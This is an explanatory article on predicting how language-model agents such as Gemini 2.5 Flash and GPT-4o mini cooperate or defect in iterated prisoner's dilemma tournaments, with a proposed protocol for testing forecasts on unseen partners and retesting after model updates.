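When the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 agents to 16. The other 8 survivors played suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, so there was almost no cooperation left in the final population. GPT-4o mini, which cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, had disappeared by the third phase. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves, which suits the incentives because the game had only a 25% chance of continuing after each round.

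Measurements from a longer game would not have predicted this. When the game had a 10% chance of ending each round, Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves, and almost always after both players had cooperated. Its rule changed with the chance of ending stated in the prompt, before it knew anything about its partner, so the change is not evidence that it adapts to partners. A forecast for a population therefore needs to use rules measured under the same stated conditions.

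When the chance of ending was 25%, the population that included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini didn't change. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium "sweet spot", but rounding could also have caused it. A strategy with two agents gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the mean, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. In a large population without rounding, a strategy that scored 5% above the mean each time would have grown by almost half. Each tournament also ran only once.

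Two of the tournaments happen to test how models behave with new partners. In both, a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but the first tournament had mostly classic strategies, while the second had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a program that guesses its partner's strategy, and a random player. After a partner exploited it, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5% of the time in the first tournament and 47.3% in the second. Gemini cooperated 3.4% and 9.1% of the time.

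A single memory-1 rule can't produce such different rates, except by chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini recognized more sophisticated opponents and adjusted, but a fixed rule with a longer memory could also produce the difference. For example, a model that usually forgives a first defection but not a fifth in a row will look more forgiving among partners who seldom defect, such as the language models in the second tournament. The higher rates are also less certain because defections were uncommon there.

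### When agents remember earlier partners

Each match in these tournaments began with an empty history, so no model could use what it had learned from one partner when playing the next. Deployed agents may keep notes, and the order in which they meet their partners can then greatly affect how they behave.

Imagine an agent that estimates how likely a new partner is to be cooperative. After meeting k cooperative and m hostile partners, its estimate is

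(k + 1) / (k + m + 2)

Suppose an agent uses its past partners to estimate how likely the next one is to cooperate, and opens with cooperation if the estimate is at least one half. If it meets five cooperative partners and then five hostile ones, it opens with cooperation all ten times. If it meets the same partners in reverse order, it does so only with the first. If its memory were cleared before each test, it would always open with cooperation, and a round-robin table built from such tests would show it doing so in every pairing.

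An agent without notes may still see its partner's record. Tewolde and colleagues didn't apply replicator dynamics to their games with changing partners, because a model's payoff there depends on the whole group and can't be divided into pairs. The rise to 0.992 therefore applies to a population whose members keep one partner for a whole game, not to a market where partners change after each deal.

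Adaptive agents also give others a reason to influence them, as in the experiment where new agents learned to extort an agent trained to adapt. A table of results from pairing today's agents can't include a partner that someone later designs to exploit one of them.

### Testing a forecast on unseen partners

To find out whether a rule predicts anything, an experimenter has to test it on partners that weren't used to measure it. Holding out random rounds from the same games is too easy a test, because an adaptive player's average responses to a given partner will be similar in both halves of the data. A fixed rule could therefore pass even though the player is learning.

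A sound protocol has four steps.

1. Measure each model's rule against some of the scripts, with separate rates for the four outcomes.
2. Before running any new games, write down a forecast for the remaining scripts, for pairings of models and for at least one mixed group. Write down a second forecast that uses only each model's average cooperation rate.
3. Play the new games under the same prompt, with enough repetitions to estimate how much the results vary by chance.
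4. Compare the errors of the two forecasts, treating each pairing or group as one observation.

One way to express the comparison is

skill = 1 − Σ (observed − rule forecast)² / Σ (observed − average forecast)²

A skill of 0 means the rule predicts no better than the averages, and a negative value means it does worse. Even a correct rule will score below 1, because no forecast can remove sampling error. If single games vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of five games has a standard error of 13 points.

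The mixed groups should differ in composition, for example with one, three and five defectors among six players. If the rule predicts pairs well but fails in groups, the likely causes are features that pairs lack, such as public records, shared payoffs or memory of earlier partners. If it fails even with a single unseen scripted partner, the experimenter should revisit the measurement before running larger tests.

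Much of this could start with existing public data, because sixteen of the models that Affonso tested played both scripts and one another. A researcher could measure each model's rule from its games with scripts, then predict how all 120 pairings play the canonical prisoner's dilemma. The published results suggest that averages alone would predict these games poorly, since cooperative models cooperated well below their usual rates when they met models that defect.

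The Concordia contest, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, used more realistic encounters, placing language-model agents in social dilemmas described in words. Its scores measure how well agents do in new situations, but testing whether anyone could have predicted their behavior requires a forecast made in advance.

Real markets would be an even harder test because agents there can choose their partners, negotiate in free text and leave. None of the tournaments or simulations above checked a forecast against agents trading in a real market, so their results are best read as predictions for repeated games with the same rules.

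### Retesting after a model update

A forecast also becomes outdated when a developer replaces the model. Selection changes a population gradually, but an update can change every agent running on the same model within a day. Cooperation has risen between model generations at some companies and fallen at others, so it isn't safe to assume that a new version will play like the old one.

An average cooperation rate may not even give the direction of the change. The table shows, in percent, the results of applying the recursion for two copies to Affonso's response rates.

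| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Reported average | Long-run forecast with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 50.3 | 36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 11.1 | 28.5 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 56.8 | 2 |

Gemini 3 Flash cooperated twice as often as its predecessor in ten-round games, but its forecast cooperation rate in a very long game between two copies is lower because it hardly ever forgives a defection. Part of the gap comes from its habit of defecting in a known last round. If it always does so, its cooperation rates in the other rounds are higher and the forecast rises to about 5%, still well below its predecessor's 19%. As with Claude, the forecast would be far too low if the model never defects first after mutual cooperation, so a retest should separately measure how often it does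 so.

The experimenter should run the old and new versions side by side when both are still available. Comparing new results with archived ones risks confusing a change in the model with a change in the prompt, the default settings or the software. The experimenter should also keep the scripts, payoffs and sampling settings fixed. Affonso designed his set of games to be reused in this way, and Willis and colleagues released their code so that others could repeat the analysis with later models.

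Cooperation after a defection fell from 18% with GPT-4o Mini to 3% with GPT-5 Mini. A first check of about 70 games with each version would usually be enough to detect a fall that large, counting each game as one observation. Detecting a change of two or three percentage points would take thousands of games. If the first check shows a large shift, the experimenter should measure the whole rule again and recalculate every pairing that involves the model.

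Updates can also change what agents do outside repeated games. Affonso cites a study of AI shopping agents by Allouah and colleagues in which agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker for 45% of purchases, while agents running on GPT-5.1 chose it for 6%. A seller of that tracker who had used tests with Claude Sonnet 4 to forecast demand from GPT-5.1 agents would have greatly overestimated it.
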